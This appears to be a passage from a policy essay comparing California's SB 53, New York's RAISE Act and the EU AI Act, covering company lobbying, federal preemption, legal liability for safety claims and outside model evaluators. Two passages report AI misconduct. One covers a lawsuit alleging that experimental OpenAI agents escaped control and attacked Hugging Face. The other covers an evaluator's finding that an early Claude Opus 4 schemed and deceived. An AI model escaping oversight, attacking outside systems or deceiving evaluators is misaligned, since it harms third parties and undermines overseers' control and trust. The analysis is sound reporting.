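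The fourth premise has little support. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier. The frameworks made a disclosure law easier to write and probably easier to pass, but they did not prevent the veto of SB 1047.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* suggested that it might have withstood lobbying better than California's SB 53. Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable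 risk of critical harm. New York's deadline for reporting incidents remained shorter than California's.

Lawmakers can copy a weak law as easily as a good standard. After California accepted $1 million fines and no ban on dangerous releases, Hochul and the companies could use its law as a model when asking New York to accept much the same terms.

The European Union wrote binding duties into its AI Act first, in 2024. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet those duties. Its chapter on safety and security borrows the idea of a framework with risk thresholds and adds outside evaluation and incident reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other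 way that it does.

Much of the weakening in Europe, or at least the lobbying for it, came earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk", while Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. OpenAI argued that a model like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted it for a specific use.

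| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
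| Who can seek or impose it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California counts as a large developer. It is trivial for the biggest developers, so SB 53 depends heavily on their wanting to avoid the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Critics can object that a law like SB 53 holds a company only to its own rules. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Suppose one developer lists twelve tests for biological weapons risks in its framework, and another promises only "appropriate testing". The first breaks the law if it runs eleven of its tests, while the second can run two and argue that two were appropriate. Developers would therefore have good reason to keep their frameworks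 vague.

The developer can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer whose framework included a promise to pause, like Anthropic's from 2023, could lawfully drop that promise if it explained why.

The objection is largely right about the framework, but it doesn't apply to the duties that companies did not write, such as reporting incidents and not misleading the public. The law also changes what outsiders can do about a broken promise. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accusation as a possible breach of SB 53. Three years earlier, the group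 could only have complained that OpenAI was unreliable. But the group still has to persuade the attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty.

Anthropic also argues that competition gives developers a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that writing existing practice into law stops them from gaining an advantage by publishing less. This argument is sound for disclosure, but a developer could still comply by accurately disclosing that it does very little testing.

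Anthropic also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, and warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions. But legislators had removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, so any change will need another bill.

### What the companies lobbied for

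The Future of Life Institute compiled companies' positions on AI legislation up to mid-2025. The institute campaigns for regulation and sometimes treats a trade association's position as evidence of a member's, but its findings on the largest American developers are still useful to compare with those companies' pledges.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|
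| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | No public position found |

Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the White House commitments of 2023, and they did not break them by opposing SB 1047. A company can believe in testing its models and still object to liability, or to following different rules in every state. But in 2025 all three supported overriding state laws, although Congress had not passed a national law to replace them. If Congress had passed only the override, the companies' voluntary promises would have been the main safety rules left in the United States.

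OpenAI tried more directly to substitute voluntary arrangements for state law. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An agreement that a company can leave is a poor replacement for a statute. There is still a fair case against making companies report the same facts twice, and SB 53 lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports.

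Trade associations did much of the arguing over SB 53. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (whose members include Meta), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. A company can publish a safety pledge under its own name and leave an association to fight the bill, so any comparison of its pledges with its lobbying has to include its associations' lobbying.

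Anthropic's record is more favourable to regulation, but it helped to soften SB 1047 before its chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after legislators had removed the audit requirement. A law that required what Anthropic already did would cost it little and might burden competitors that did less. Its opposition to the federal override is better evidence of its preferences, because the override would have exempted Anthropic from the state laws too.

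The companies and their leaders also pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees and committed $20 million to one for California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

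These are early commitments, not totals for the 2026 elections, but they suggest that opponents of strict regulation started with several times as much money as its supporters. This money may also preempt legislation politically, because a legislator who might dismiss a safety pledge as public relations may still hesitate to sponsor a bill after seeing what a well-funded committee did to Bores.

### The federal override

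By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November 2025.

President Trump then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where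 it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The state law would then give way even though Congress had passed no statute to displace it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do this. Its objection is strong, because a president's instructions to federal officials do not repeal a state law. A court could still accept a particular challenge, and a threat can work before any court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The center complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed, but legislators also had other critics of the original act to satisfy.

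ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them against it. That month the White House was also offering Congress a trade, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). If Congress blocked state AI laws, the administration would back federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age verification.

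The leading bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their first draft in June, which one safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

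The FRONTIER Act is a better bargain than the cigarette law of 1965 because it would give the whole country the outside audits that California's legislators removed. Its weakness is that states could not add to it if the audits turned out to be poor.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different rule, which she calls "floor preemption". If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, an ordinary override could void New York's 72-hour deadline. A floor would keep that deadline in force and override only weaker state rules. The comparison would be harder if a state required stricter audits than federal law but allowed slower reports, and somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's drafters are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

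### How companies influence policy

Lobbying on bills is only one way an industry can influence the rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how influence might turn into regulatory capture. They count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so companies that give a regulator accurate technical advice are not capturing that regulator, even if they benefit.

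Wei conducted 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts worked in American government, universities or civil society, with a few from Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei asked the experts what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Two other researchers coded the transcripts independently.

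The experts identified agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers pay attention to, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They identified direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in nine. Policymakers' deference to high-status people and influence over the media each came up in seven.

Most of the experts worried more about weak rules, or none at all, than about large companies seeking strict rules to keep out small competitors, which popular accounts of regulatory capture often describe. Their worries included the industry being left to regulate itself. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

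The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how powerful it is, and people may have mentioned some channels only because the table reminded them. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 1047 and the federal override. Still, the list helps show what pledges and consultations might do. A developer that publishes a safety framework is helping to set the agenda. SB 53 follows the frameworks in concentrating on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It does not help translators who lose work to AI. That could be a sensible choice of priorities, or it could be a case of regulation emphasising certain goals at the expense of others, as some of the experts feared.

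Copying a company's standard into law is therefore the main step in the argument for pledges, but it can also lead to regulatory capture, depending on what lawmakers add to the standard.

### Liability for public statements

A pledge can have legal force even where no AI law applies, because companies may not deceive the people they deal with. Under American consumer-protection law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer could face a deception claim if it promised to keep dangerous models isolated and knew that it did not. It would be much harder to sue for merely saying that it cared about safety, since courts usually assume that no reasonable person relies on vague self-praise.

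California is testing this against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

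Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but the complaint alleges that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. To prove deception, Bonta will have to show that the assurances were misleading, not just that the safeguards failed.

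The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The case could therefore matter to developers in states with no AI law. The complaint names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. Thirteen months earlier, Bonta had accepted the Foundation's control of the business as a protection for the public.

Bonta has said that his office is "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*). The FTC was also reportedly investigating several developers (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). If so, the agency was investigating the companies' conduct in the same months that it was proposing to set aside state laws meant to restrain that conduct.

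Securities law protects investors in a similar way. An investor who sues for fraud generally has to prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, and that the statement caused a loss. But if a material error appears in the document a company files when it first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue the company without proving intent. Since November 2026 this has applied to what Anthropic told investors about its governance and risks.

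The first American enforcement cases over exaggerated claims about AI concerned its usefulness, not its safety. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating how they used AI. A safety claim could matter just as much to investors if a failure would bring lawsuits or drive away customers.

Liability makes a precise promise more credible because breaking it costs more, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits that problem by requiring developers to publish a framework. However, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it cannot ensure that the framework is specific.

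### Outside evaluators and their access

A court case can uncover a company's records, but only after something has gone wrong. Outside evaluators can examine a model earlier, if the developer lets them. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release under voluntary agreements. Independent groups such as METR do similar work by arrangement with each developer.

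The terms of an outside evaluation can affect what the public learns. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had seen sensitive information. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, but the right to approve a text extends beyond protecting them. Because METR disclosed the condition, readers could at least take it into account.

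Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results about their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included advice from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too often. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the released model, which Anthropic had since changed. They learned of it because Anthropic gave Apollo access to the early version and chose to publish the result.

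The European Commission has a stronger position under the AI Act, which lets it demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them.

| | Government institutes | Independent testers | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | Models and information that the developer agrees to share | Whatever their agreement with the developer covers | Models, including source code, that it formally requests |
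| Who chooses and pays them? | Governments, though a developer can decline to take part | The developer invites them; METR does not take payment from developers for evaluations | The EU and its taxpayers |
| May they publish? | Yes, within the limits of their agreements | It depends on the agreement, and sometimes on the developer's approval | Yes, apart from trade secrets and other confidential information |
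| What must happen if they object? | Nothing | Nothing | It can order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can impose fines |

Evaluators' access played no part in uncovering the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An evaluator who receives a model to test doesn't see the computers the developer trains it on, so even a thorough evaluation could have missed the fault. The "employee-like access" that Anthropic says it is giving METR might reveal such problems, but no law requires the company to continue it.

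SB 53 would make it a little easier to notice if a large developer stopped giving outside evaluators access. The developer's report on its next frontier model would have to show that the evaluators' role had shrunk, although the developer would not have to explain why.
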